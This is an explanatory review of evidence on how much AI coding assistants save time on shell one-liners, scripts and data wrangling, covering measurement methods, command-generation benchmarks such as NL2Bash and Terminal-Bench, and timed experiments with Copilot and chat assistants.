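# How much AI assistants speed up scripting, shell commands and data wrangling: the evidence

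## Routine tasks, AI assistants and how time saved is measured

A lot of computer work consists of small jobs that a person could do by hand but would rather leave to a few lines of code, such as counting entries in a log file, renaming the documents in a folder or combining two spreadsheets. System administrators, analysts, researchers and programmers do this work between other tasks, and often throw the code away after running it. Since about 2021 they have been able to get the code from an AI assistant, meaning any tool built on a large language model that helps a person write, explain or run code. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text, including code, to predict what comes next. Researchers and companies have published many figures for the time such assistants save, but the figures disagree, partly because the jobs and tools differ and partly because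 the people reporting them measure different things.

### Three small jobs

A web server writes one line to a log file for every request it receives. In the format shown in Linux Journal's *Counting with uniq*, each line begins with the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. Someone who wants to know which addresses send the most requests can type this into the shell, the program that reads typed commands and runs them:

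```
awk '{ print $1 }' access.log | sort | uniq -c | sort -rn | head
```

Programmers call this a one-liner. The vertical bars are pipes, which pass the output of one program to the next. `awk` prints the first field of each line, `sort` groups identical addresses, `uniq -c` collapses each group into one line with a count, the second `sort` puts the largest counts on top, and `head` keeps the first ten. The first `sort` is needed because `uniq` detects repeated lines only when they are adjacent, according to GNU's manual page, *uniq invocation*. Without it, the command still prints a tidy list, but the counts are wrong. A fault like this, which gives a wrong result and no error message, is called a silent error.

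Shell one-liners saved time long before AI, for people who already knew the programs involved. GNU's *Putting the tools together* estimates that it would take about two hours to write a program in the C language that lists everyone logged on to a machine, without duplicates. Four small programs joined by pipes do the same job.

The second job is a script to rename four hundred scanned letters in a folder. The files have names like `scan 31-01-2024.pdf`, and their owner wants the year first so that they sort by date. Half a dozen lines of Bash or Python can extract the date from each name and rename the file. If two letters from the same day get the same new name, one may overwrite the other, so a careful user has the script print the old and new names before it changes anything.

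The third is a join, a common step in data wrangling (reading, cleaning, reshaping and combining data for analysis). One table lists orders with a customer number, and another lists customers with their region. To total sales by region, the code must match rows on the customer number. This takes little typing, but somebody has to decide what happens to orders whose customer is missing from the second table, and if a customer appears there twice, the join will count each of their orders twice.

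Jobs like these suit an assistant partly because the syntax is hard to remember. Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, point to Bash's many utilities, each with its own options, and to manual pages that can confuse as much as they help. One of their examples is a request to list the files in a directory that were last accessed over an hour ago, which is answered by `find /workspace -type f -amin +60`. A person who needs this twice a year may remember `find` but forget that `-amin` counts minutes since the last access, `-mmin` minutes since the last modification, and `-atime` days since the last access. The answer is also short enough to read in full, and the user can often try it at once on a copy or a few lines of data. Such a trial is better at showing that a command runs than that it did what the user meant, because a wrong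 count of addresses looks just like a right one.

### Completion tools, chat assistants and coding agents

It is most useful to sort AI assistants by who runs the code, as Quispe and Xu (2026) do in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*. Older tools propose text that the user must read, insert and run, while newer ones operate the computer themselves.

A completion tool suggests the next lines as the user types. GitHub Copilot began as a tool of this kind, released as a preview in June 2021. For the log job, the user would write a comment describing the count in a script, and the tool would suggest the line of code below it. A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT as released in November 2022, answers a written request with code that the user copies and runs. Unless the user pastes in a few lines of the log, the assistant has to guess its format.

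A coding agent edits files and runs commands itself, in several steps. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop towards a goal, with tools that let it act on its surroundings. For the log job, an agent can open the file, find the address, run a command, read the output and try again if the output looks wrong. Quispe and Xu say mass-market agents arrived between November 2024 and May 2025.

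A product name alone doesn't identify the kind of assistant a study tested. The name Copilot covered much less in 2022 than it does now, when GitHub uses it for inline suggestions, a chat window and several agents. The agents typically ask for approval before they run commands in a user's terminal.

### Converting one measure into another

Some studies report the percentage reduction in time per task, and others report the percentage increase in tasks finished. The two percentages must be converted to the same measure before they can be compared. If an assistant cuts the time per task by a fraction s, speed rises to 1/(1 − s) times what it was. If it raises the number of tasks finished in the same hours by a fraction g, the time per task falls by a fraction g/(1 + g).

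Two well-known results are hard to compare because one measures time per task and the other measures tasks finished. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) timed programmers on a single exercise, which took an average of 71.17 minutes with a completion tool and 160.89 without. That is 55.8% less time per task, or 126% more tasks per hour. Peng and colleagues also call it a 55.8% increase in productivity, which, read literally, would mean only 36% less time. Cui, Demirer and colleagues, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, found that developers with a completion tool finished 26% more tasks at work. If hours and task sizes stayed the same, that is about 21% less time per task. In tasks per hour, the first effect was nearly five times the second, although the published figures of 55.8% and 26% make it look only about twice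 as large. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, calls 55.8% the most repeated productivity figure in its collection and notes that every later study of a broader population found a smaller effect.

The measured time saving also depends on how tasks are averaged. In an invented example, a one-liner takes 2 minutes by hand and 3 with an assistant, and a script takes 60 minutes by hand and 40 with an assistant. Total time falls from 62 minutes to 43, a saving of 31%. But the ratios of assisted to unassisted time are 1.5 and 0.67, and their arithmetic mean shows 8% more time. The geometric mean, which is what a study estimates when it analyses the logarithm of time, shows no change. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, re-analysed 246 programming tasks from one trial and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the average. Lijo recommends comparing total hours, since that is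 what a manager usually wants to know. The choice matters a lot for routine work, where very short jobs can make up most of the tasks but little of the total time.

The measured gain also depends on which tasks are counted. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and studies their effects on work, gives the example of an engineer who completes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) in an eight-hour day, at one hour each. An assistant then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer keeps the same split of hours. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work, which includes eight pull requests, takes eight hours instead of the twelve it would have taken without the assistant, a gain of 50%. Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between these two figures. This problem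 also affects scripting, because a person who now writes a script for a chore they used to skip can report saving an hour that they would never have spent.

Studies measure productivity in so many ways that their results are rarely directly comparable. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 studies of coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it. They concluded that even for time, often only the direction of the effect can be compared across studies, not its size.

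### A formula for the time an assistant takes

A fair comparison sets the time a job takes by hand against everything the assisted route costs, including the cost of errors that turn up later. In minutes:

**time with AI = a + w + c + p·d·r + p·(1 − d)·L**

The table defines the symbols and gives them invented values for one shell command.

| Symbol | Meaning | User catches every error | User catches 70% |
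|---|---|---|---|
| a | minutes spent asking, that is, putting the request into words | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| w | minutes spent waiting for the answer | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| c | minutes spent checking it | 1 | 1 |
| p | chance that the answer contains an error | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| d | chance that the user catches an error if there is one | 1 | 0.7 |
| r | minutes to repair an error the user has caught | 4 | 4 |
| L | minutes lost later to an error the user missed | 120 | 120 |
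| | **Expected time with AI** | **2.3** | **about 7.5** |

Suppose that finding the command in a manual takes 8 minutes. The assistant cuts this to 2.3 minutes if the user catches every error. If the user misses three errors in ten and each missed error wastes two hours later, nearly all of the saving disappears.

A stopwatch would not show this, because a user who misses errors spends less time repairing them. It would record 2.1 minutes in the second case, slightly better than in the first. This problem is central to *Counting the Bandages*, in which Lijo contrasts a "stopwatch view" of time saved with a "ledger view" that follows the work until somebody uses it. Lijo recommends reporting the break-even point, which is how much time a missed error would have to waste to cancel out the time saved. Here it is about 131 minutes, if work by hand contains no errors. A missed error in the answer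 to an idle question about web traffic wastes far less time than that, so the assistant is worth using, but one in a script that renames the only copy of a firm's records could waste far more.

People working by hand also make silent errors, and the comparison should include them. If 2% of the commands looked up in the manual were wrong and nobody noticed, the unassisted total would rise from 8 minutes to 10.4. More checking can also save time overall. If spending three minutes on it instead of one raised the share of errors caught from 70% to 95%, the assisted total would fall from 7.5 minutes to 5.2.

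A user who can type the command from memory in one minute loses time with the assistant in both columns, and would even if it never made a mistake, because asking, waiting and checking take 1.7 minutes. Those 1.7 minutes also limit the speed-up for everyone else. If a task takes 8 minutes by hand, better accuracy cannot raise the speed-up above 8/1.7, or about 4.7 times, unless the user also spends less time asking, waiting or checking.

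Published formulas differ mainly in how they treat failure. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), on IT and security operations, assumes that a wrong answer means doing the whole task again by hand. For the shell command, that would make r equal to 8 and raise the first total only from 2.3 minutes to 2.9, but the assumption matters much more for long tasks. *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional assignments, similarly counts the model's time, an expert's review time and, whenever the output falls short, the full time to do the task by hand. Lijo calculates from its figures (404 minutes by hand, 109 for review) that GPT-5 could speed up this work by a factor of at most 3.6, however good its drafts.

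Measuring time saved is more complicated with agents. An error in an early step can spoil every later one, so *When Should Users Check?* (2025) divides the user's time into confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing. Waiting is negligible for a one-liner from a chat assistant, but *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) estimates that it makes up roughly 58–98% of the combined cost of user time and model charges in the agent tasks it compares. That estimate counts the wait as lost time, though many users do something else in the meantime.

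### What each kind of study can establish

Tests that run models without users estimate p, the chance of a wrong answer. They cannot measure time saved, because no user spends time writing a request, waiting for the answer or checking it.

In a randomized trial, chance decides which people or tasks get the assistant, so any other difference between the groups is due to chance. METR (2026) describes one version, in which developers wrote down each task they planned to do and a random draw then allowed or forbade AI for it. Such a trial can establish the average effect for the people, tasks and tools in it, but not how often the assistant helped, because nobody does the same task afresh both with and without it. From METR's early-2025 data, Lijo could conclude only that AI helped on between 3% and 82% of tasks.

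Chance still affects a trial's result, and a confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. The level is usually 95%, meaning that if the trial were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true value. In METR's early-2025 trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. When some of the same developers took part in a later trial, their tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. That result is compatible with a large saving, no effect, or a modest loss. Even well-known results can have wide intervals. Peng and colleagues report one from 21% to 89% less time, or 1.3 to 9 times the speed. Cui and colleagues' standard error implies a range of roughly 6% to 46% more tasks completed.

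Randomization also doesn't correct for which developers join a trial or which tasks they submit. In METR's later trial, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR therefore thinks its estimate of the speed-up is probably too low.

When researchers cannot randomize who uses a tool, they can measure how people change after adopting it and compare that with the change among people who have not adopted it yet. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as a better model in a chat assistant they all used. Quispe and Xu did this with 5,346 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the month of their first visible use of the agent Claude Code, developers worked in 2.5 more programming languages, compared with an earlier average of 0.9. But they chose when to start,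 and someone may install an agent because they have just decided to write a program in an unfamiliar language. That decision would then explain both the adoption and the extra language. Quispe and Xu therefore call their result an association.

Self-reports are easy to collect and cover work that experiments miss, including throwaway commands that leave no record. They can show what people use assistants for and how they feel about them. They are much less reliable for measuring time saved, because respondents have to imagine how long the job would have taken without the assistant. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. The 349 technical workers whom METR (2026) surveyed reported a median gain of 3 times when asked about speed, but 1.4 to 2 times when asked about the value of their work.

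## How often models write a correct command or script

Researchers estimate p, the error rate in the formula above, using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They give a model a few hundred instructions in English and count how many of the commands it writes do the job. In a benchmark of shell commands, each instruction comes with a reference command that the model does not see, and a grader, usually another program, decides whether the model's command does the same job. Judging this is harder than it sounds, and grading mistakes affect most of the scores below.

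### Deciding whether two commands do the same job

Suppose the instruction is to count the text files in a directory. The reference is the first command below, and a model writes the second:

```
ls *.txt | wc -l
find . -name '*.txt' | wc -l
```

In a directory that contains only five text files, both commands print 5. If there is also a subdirectory with three more text files, the first command prints 5 and the second prints 8. A grader that tries the commands only in the directory without a subdirectory will mark the model's answer correct. The instruction doesn't mention subdirectories, so it doesn't establish which count is right.

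Graders also reject some correct commands. Westenfelder and colleagues give the example of `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h`, which both report how much disk space the current directory uses. The first prints a bare number and the second adds a unit, so a grader that compares the text of the outputs may reject a correct answer. Comparing the commands themselves works even less well, because `awk` and `sed` can do the same job in completely different syntax, and changing one option can alter a result entirely. Every grader is an approximation, because no procedure can decide correctly for every pair of Bash programs whether they are equivalent.

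To find out how good the approximations are, Westenfelder and colleagues wrote two different correct commands for each of 300 instructions, giving 600 instruction-command pairs, all checked by hand. A good grader should accept the two commands for the same instruction as equivalent and reject a command paired with one from ten rows further down the list. A grader that compared the programs and options in the two commands was right 60% of the time, and GPT-4, judging the commands without running them, was right 76% of the time. The best grader was right 95% of the time. It ran both commands in identical containers (isolated copies of a Linux system) and then asked GPT-4 whether the outputs answered the instruction equally well. The paper calls this result "95% confidence", but it is the accuracy on 600 comparisons, not a confidence interval.

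The reference answers can be wrong too. Westenfelder and colleagues checked an older test set of 224 pairs of instructions and commands and found errors in 102, plus another 11 that were duplicates. Some instructions described impossible tasks, some reference commands did not do what the instruction asked, and some containers lacked a file that the command needed. A perfect model would have lost marks on many of these pairs. Creating and checking the new set took more than 100 hours, which helps explain why it has only 300 instructions.

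### Scores from early 2025

The table shows the share of instructions that selected models translated correctly, first with a plain request and then with the method that worked best for each model.

| Model | Plain request | Best result | Method behind the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 74% | Plain request |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 72% | Extra text stripped from the answer |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 73% | 25 examples added to the request |
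| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58% | 69% | 25 examples added to the request |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 46% | 56% | 25 examples added to the request |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 26% | 58% | Extra text stripped from the answer |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 12% | 37% | Further training on 40,939 pairs |

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and a model with more of them is usually more capable. The small models gained most, largely because they often surrounded the command with explanations or formatting that the grader could not run. Someone using a chat window would copy only the command, so the best results are probably closer to what a person would experience.

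Models also had trouble choosing the right program. In Llama 3.1, the correct first word of a command was on average far less probable than the words after it, so a model that started with the right program usually got the options right too. The user in the earlier example, by contrast, remembered `find` but not `-amin`.

The 74% score for GPT-4o may be too low. Westenfelder and colleagues scored the models with a cheaper grader that, when checked, was right in 90% of comparisons. It rejected 17% of the pairs of equivalent commands and accepted about 3% of the pairs that weren't equivalent. If it made mistakes at the same rates on GPT-4o's answers, the model's true accuracy was about 89%. This estimate assumes that GPT-4o's wrong answers are as easy to spot as the mismatched commands in the check.

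### Models small enough for one graphics card

In *Local LLMs for NL2Bash*, a paper for a workshop at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens argue that commands taken from other rows of the list are too easy a test, because they do a different job altogether and almost any grader will reject them. They instead wrote wrong commands of the kind a model might produce, such as one that deletes every file in a directory when the instruction mentions only text files. Against these, the 2025 grader would have performed best with a threshold of 0.92 for calling two outputs the same, much stricter than the 0.75 it used. If the looser threshold let through about half of the plausible wrong answers, the wrong commands the grader accepted would roughly offset the correct ones it rejected, and 74% would be about right after all.

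Jacobs and colleagues then tested 22 openly available models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, that can run on a single consumer graphics card. Organisations that cannot send confidential data to an outside company may have to use models like these. They used the same 300 instructions, except for twelve that could not be scored reliably, and ten ways of wording the request. Each model had three turns per attempt, and after each turn it received the output of its commands and could try again. A task counted as solved if at least two of three attempts succeeded.

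The best result was 82%, from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a prompt that explained the setting and allowed more than one command. The worst was 6%, from two of the smallest models when the prompt included automatically retrieved worked examples. Averaged over all the models, a simple request scored 60%, a request to act as a Linux expert 62%, a request to reason step by step 56%, and a prompt with retrieved examples 37%.

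Much of that last drop came from how the examples were supplied. The software had cut off 55% of them to save space, and models often tried to finish the broken example rather than do the task. Irrelevant examples also led models to use the wrong program, such as `ln`, which makes a link to a file, instead of `cp`, which copies it. Manual pages were less harmful, but the search found a relevant one in only 23% of cases. A relevant page improved performance by 3.6% and an irrelevant one reduced it by 6.4%, so pasting documentation into a request probably helps only if it is relevant.

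The 82% and the earlier 74% are not comparable. The same model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored at most 56% in the 2025 study and 73% in this one, so the difference must come from the extra turns, the prompts and the grading. Neither study included the leading models of late 2026, so an error rate of 18% or 26% is a poor guide to how often those models will get a one-line command wrong.

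### Terminal-Bench

The leading models have been tested on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of longer command-line jobs for coding agents. Each task has its own container, a human-written solution and a set of tests, according to *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark's second version. The tests check the agent's work instead of comparing its commands with a reference, so the agent can solve the task in its own way.

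Nichols, in *How we scored #1 on Terminal-Bench (52%)*, describes a task in the first version that involved removing all the API keys from a codebase. API keys are the secret codes that programs use to identify themselves to online services. The agent has to search the files and work out which strings are keys. Another task was to repair a Python installation with tangled packages. Both resemble chores that a system administrator might give an assistant, though they take more steps than a log count.

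Scores on tasks like these have risen quickly. Terminal-Bench (2025) reported that the best agent in June 2025 resolved 52% of the tasks in the benchmark's first version. On October 1, 2026, the three best models on version 2.1 scored 87.6%, 87.3% and 85.8% in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. The gap between first and third was less than two tasks out of 89. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that, once the maintainers had repaired the faulty tasks, every task had been solved by at least one agent.

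The gaps between models widen again on harder tasks. Terminal-Bench's maintainers compared six models on versions 2.1 and 3.0 of the benchmark. All six scored between 75% and 84% on the older version and between 14% and 34% on the newer one. Claude Fable 5's score fell from 83.8% to 33.8% because version 3.0 includes harder jobs, such as designing circuits, writing formal proofs and producing sheet music.

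Within months, the leading systems had roughly doubled the best of those scores on later versions of the benchmark. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks and gives agents up to eight hours for each. In Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1%. Version 4.1 has the same tasks with updated tests. Snorkel AI, one of the project's sponsors, ranks Copilot Fusion first on this version with 71.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, both with 65.8%. Copilot Fusion is a GitHub product that chooses among several companies' models for each job.

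A model's 66% score on version 4.1 is not its success rate on routine work such as counting log entries, because the maintainers look for tasks that still tell models apart. When they prepared version 4.0, they removed two tasks as "saturated", meaning that all of the latest models solved them in five tries out of five. The benchmark therefore moves away from routine work as models master it. The near-tie on version 2.1 suggests that the leading models no longer differ much in accuracy on routine terminal tasks, although even those tasks are harder than most one-liners.

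Models with similar scores can differ widely in price and speed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 58.2% in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, but the full run cost about $3,300 with Astra and $600 with Sol. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists a duration of 38 minutes for GPT-5.5 and 8 minutes for Claude Opus 4.8, which scored three points lower. For a chore that takes ten minutes by hand, a 30-minute difference would matter far more than three points of accuracy.

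The software around the model also matters, so users may get different results from the same model in different tools. On version 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.2% inside OpenAI's Codex program and 78% inside Terminus 2, the benchmark team's agent.

Terminal-Bench has also had faulty tasks, though fewer than the older set of Bash commands. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. One task called for a database query in PostgreSQL, but its tests were written for Spark SQL, a different dialect. Repairing the tasks raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking. The rankings are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages, although the percentages matter more to anyone who wants to know how often an answer will be wrong.

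### Benchmarks of data work

Tests of data-wrangling code can miss mistakes when the test data is too clean. For the join of orders and customers described earlier, a grader could compare the model's sales totals with correct ones. But if every customer appears exactly once in the test data, code that would count some orders twice when a customer is duplicated still passes. To catch the most likely mistakes, the test data has to include a duplicate customer and an order whose customer is missing.

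Current benchmarks of office data work tend to test larger tasks than joining two tables. AA-AnalystAgent, run by Artificial Analysis, gives agents spreadsheets and documents and asks quantitative questions that a business or data analyst might face. MBABench 2.0 has agents build financial models in spreadsheets, across 101 tasks written by experts. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, as the leader on MBABench with 15.8%, twice the score of the next two entries. These tasks separate the leading AI models, but building a financial model requires many decisions about structure and assumptions, so a low score is weak evidence of how well an agent can clean a column of dates or match two tables.

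### What the scores leave out

Benchmark builders try to remove the vague requests that users often send. In the older set that Westenfelder and colleagues checked, 57 of the 224 instructions asked for something impossible or left out information the task required. The researchers repaired or discarded these before scoring any models, which makes the test fairer but removes the cases in which an assistant should ask what the user meant.

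Benchmark builders also give each container the files and software that the reference solution needs, while a user may have file names with spaces, an older version of a program or a log in an unusual format. Even prepared containers go out of date. Nine of the 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 depended on outside software that had changed since the benchmark was built, and the repaired version came out only six months after the original. The two studies of one-liners covered only English instructions and Bash, so they provide little evidence about PowerShell, the usual shell for Windows administrators.

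Benchmark scores also leave out the time users spend checking commands. Without a reference answer, users have to check correct commands as well as wrong ones. How much time a higher score saves depends on how many errors the user catches. In the invented example from the previous section, raising accuracy from 85% to 95% cuts the expected time from 2.3 minutes to 1.9 for a user who catches every error, and from about 7.5 minutes to 3.6 for a user who misses three errors in ten.

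Most benchmarks count a harmless mistake and a disastrous one equally, as one failure each. Suppose one assistant gets 10% of commands wrong and each error wastes five minutes. Another gets only 1% wrong, but a tenth of its errors destroy a day's work. Users of either assistant would lose about half a minute per command on average, but the second would score far higher. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring penalises an unwanted new file as heavily as a deleted one.

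A test may miss rare destructive commands. If a model writes such a command once in a thousand requests, a run through 300 instructions has a 74% chance of containing none. Westenfelder and colleagues saw one when Llama 3.1 correctly removed some empty folders but then deleted a system file, which corrupted the container. They replaced the container automatically and continued the test. They advise users to check every command and try it in an isolated environment first.

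## Timed experiments on short programming tasks

In a timed experiment, researchers give people the same short tasks, let some of them use an assistant, and time everyone. Most of these experiments took place before 2025 and tested assistants far weaker than today's, so their percentages are a poor guide to how much time a current assistant saves. They are still useful for what they recorded about how people use assistants, because people have to word a request, read the answer and decide whether to trust it, however good the model is.

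### Files, tables and web pages

The tasks closest to routine scripting come from an experiment that predates assistants built on large language models. Xu, Vasilescu and Neubig wrote 14 small Python tasks for *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language* (2021), basing them on popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. For example, participants had to edit a CSV file (a table stored as plain text), clean up line endings and spaces, or copy and rename files. A typical task took 15 to 40 minutes.

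The tool was a plug-in for a Python editor. The user typed a request in English, and the plug-in offered seven snippets generated by a neural network and seven copied from Stack Overflow. The 31 participants, mostly software engineers and computer science students, each attempted eight tasks in areas they already knew, four with the plug-in and four without. They could use a web browser throughout, so the experiment compared the plug-in with ordinary searching.

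Xu and colleagues found that participants took 16 seconds longer per task with the plug-in and scored 0.44 points higher out of ten for correctness, after adjusting for differences between people and between tasks. Neither difference was statistically significant. The time estimate has a standard error of 196 seconds, so it is compatible with anything from about six minutes saved to nearly seven minutes lost per task.

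Part of the trouble was that participants often typed a few keywords, as they would into a search engine. A request like "csv writer" doesn't specify what to write or where. The researchers took 50 requests that had led someone to choose a snippet, and an experienced Python programmer tried to write the code from each request alone. That worked for only 20 of them, and for 34 when the programmer could also see the file the participant was editing. The snippets from Stack Overflow also needed a lot of editing, partly because they came with sample data that participants had to delete.

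Eleven participants said the plug-in helped them find code they knew but could not fully remember, which is the same problem as forgetting the options of `find`. One participant said the plug-in saved time on easy jobs, such as going through the folders on a disk, but did not help with data processing or machine learning.

In *Expectation vs. Experience*, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) reused three of these tasks to test an early version of Copilot, which could write whole functions. Their 24 participants, all but one of them students, each did one task with Copilot and a different one with IntelliSense, an older feature that suggests a single word or symbol at a time. Everyone could search the web, and each task had a 20-minute limit. The table gives the average time of those who finished, in minutes and seconds.

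| Task | Time with Copilot | Time with IntelliSense | Failed with Copilot | Failed with IntelliSense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete two columns from a CSV file | 6:11 | 7:01 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Save every link on a web page | 11:56 | 11:44 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Draw a scatter plot to a specification | 11:06 | 13:36 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Across the three tasks, the average time was 9:18 with Copilot and 10:23 with IntelliSense, a gap that chance could easily produce. The gap also overstates Copilot's advantage, because the averages leave out people who failed, and more people failed with Copilot. If each failure counts as the full 20 minutes, the individual times average about eleven and a half minutes with either tool.

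Individual results varied widely around these averages. On the CSV task, one Copilot user finished in 78 seconds and another took more than 20 minutes. Four participants got nearly the whole program from Copilot and had little or nothing to fix. Three others got faulty code and spent the rest of their time trying to repair it. One of the three was trying to extract links from a web page, and Copilot suggested a regular expression (a pattern for matching text). These are very hard to get right for web pages, and a library that reads the page's structure would have been a better choice, but the participant kept trying to fix the suggestion until time ran out.

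In the formula for time with AI, Copilot made a and w small, but r was sometimes longer than the whole job would have taken by hand. Half of the participants said Copilot's code was hard to understand and change. That may partly reflect their level of experience, because *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of more experienced programmers, did not find the same difficulty. Three of the students who finished the scatter plot avoided the problem by splitting the task into parts and asking Copilot for one part at a time.

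### A toy web server

Peng and colleagues ran the experiment behind the 55.8% figure in May and June 2022. They hired 95 freelance programmers and gave 45 of them Copilot. The other 50 worked without it but could search the web as usual. The task was to write a toy web server in JavaScript that read a request as text and returned either the contents of a file or the right error code. It did not have to handle network traffic.

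On average, the Copilot users took less than half as long as the others, though the confidence interval was wide. The experiment with small Python jobs had a very different result, although it also used Copilot at around the same time. The design of the task probably explains some of the difference. A comment at the top of the file in which participants wrote their code listed every case the program had to handle. Copilot bases its suggestions on the surrounding code, so it probably had a complete specification before participants started typing. Participants also had twelve automatic tests to show whether they had finished. Describing the task to Copilot and checking the code therefore took much less effort than they would in ordinary work.

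Participants also had a strong reason to hurry, because the pay fell in steps from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. The clock ran from when a participant opened the assignment until the first version that passed all the tests, so it included any breaks. Four people, all without Copilot, took more than 300 minutes, but the result holds when the researchers leave them out.

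The comparison covers only the 35 people in each group who finished. The success rate was 7 percentage points higher with Copilot, but the confidence interval runs from 11 points lower to 25 points higher. Success meant passing the twelve tests, so the experiment provides little evidence about code quality beyond that.

Programmers appeared to gain more if they had less experience, were aged 25 to 44, or programmed for more hours a day. The estimated saving was about 8 minutes smaller for each year of experience and about 12 minutes larger for each daily hour of programming. These estimates come from only 70 people, and the one for experience falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is weak support for the common claim that beginners benefit most.

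### A logging service at Google

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, based their task on the web server task but made it closer to daily work at Google. They asked 96 of the company's engineers to add a service that logged messages from a made-up product. The engineers started with ten files and 474 lines of unfamiliar code, and also had to update the tests and build files.

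Half of the 96 participants used three AI features: code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and a tool that edits code on request. They took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes the others took. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and use of AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimated a saving of 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more. Only the unadjusted difference was statistically significant. All but three participants finished the task, which required getting all the tests to pass.

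The interval is wide mainly because engineers' times on the task varied so much, from about 4 minutes to 271. Timing each engineer both with and without AI would have removed much of this variation, but the team could not do so. A companion paper, *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025), explains that engineers would learn from doing a task the first time, which rules out repeating it, and that the team did not have time to design two tasks of similar complexity.

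Paradis and colleagues suspect the saving was smaller than the freelancers' because Google's engineers are more uniform and more expert. Another likely reason is that the engineers had to find their way around existing code before they could write any, and none of the three features was mainly meant to help with that. As with the freelancers, people who coded for more hours a day seemed to gain more. But senior engineers also seemed to gain more than junior ones, the opposite of what the web server experiment suggested. Neither pattern was statistically significant at Google.

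### RealHumanEval

The experiments so far each tested one tool. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared several models and two kinds of assistant. The researchers gave 263 people 35 minutes to complete as many short Python tasks as they could. They excluded anyone who completed no task or went 15 minutes without writing code, which left 243 people, 80% of them computer science students. One group of 39 had no assistant. The others had either a completion tool or a chat assistant, running on one of four models: the 7-billion or 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama (which is openly available), GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. GPT-4o was available only as a chat assistant, and its group joined later, so people were not randomly assigned to it.

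Nine of the 17 tasks were puzzles like those companies set in job interviews. Four asked participants to complete or change existing code, such as a program that stores user names and passwords. The other four, the closest to data wrangling, involved data. One of them showed a table with five columns of numbers and the table it should become. Participants had to notice that the first column turned into a running total, the second went up by one, the new third column was the sum of the old third and fourth, and two rows of zeros appeared at the bottom. Then they had to write the code in pandas, a Python library for handling tables.

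On average, people with an assistant spent 26% less time on the data tasks than people without one, 17% less on changes to existing code, and 11% more on the puzzles. Mozannar and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, since the experiment was too small to give precise results for each type of task. The poor result on puzzles may also be partly due to the researchers deliberately including some that GPT-3.5 could not solve.

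The result for data tasks makes sense if the assistant mainly supplies syntax. Someone who has recognized that a column is a running total needs only the pandas command for one, which a chat assistant can supply in seconds. But the participants without an assistant were not allowed to search the web. Someone at work who forgets the command would look it up, so the saving over ordinary practice would be smaller than 26%. On the other hand, the chat assistant could not see the task or the participant's code, and many current tools can at least see the code. A separate trial with consultants, most of whom were not programmers, tested data cleaning more directly.

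The table shows the average time per task for each model, combining completion and chat where both were available. People without an assistant averaged 400 seconds.

| Model | Change in seconds per task | Change in time | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama, 7 billion parameters | +10 | 3% more | Not reported |
| Code Llama, 34 billion parameters | −64 | 16% less | 0.12 |
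| GPT-4o | −60 | 15% less | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 | 20% less | 0.04 |

Better models helped up to a point. With chat, people using the larger Code Llama were 23% faster than people using the smaller one. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger Code Llama on HumanEval, a standard benchmark of short Python problems, but its users were only 8% faster, with an interval from 11% slower to 25% faster. GPT-4o brought no measurable improvement over GPT-3.5. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. But the formula also predicts that gains will level off, since better accuracy does not by itself shorten the time spent asking, waiting or checking. Several participants complained that the chat assistants' long explanations took time to read.

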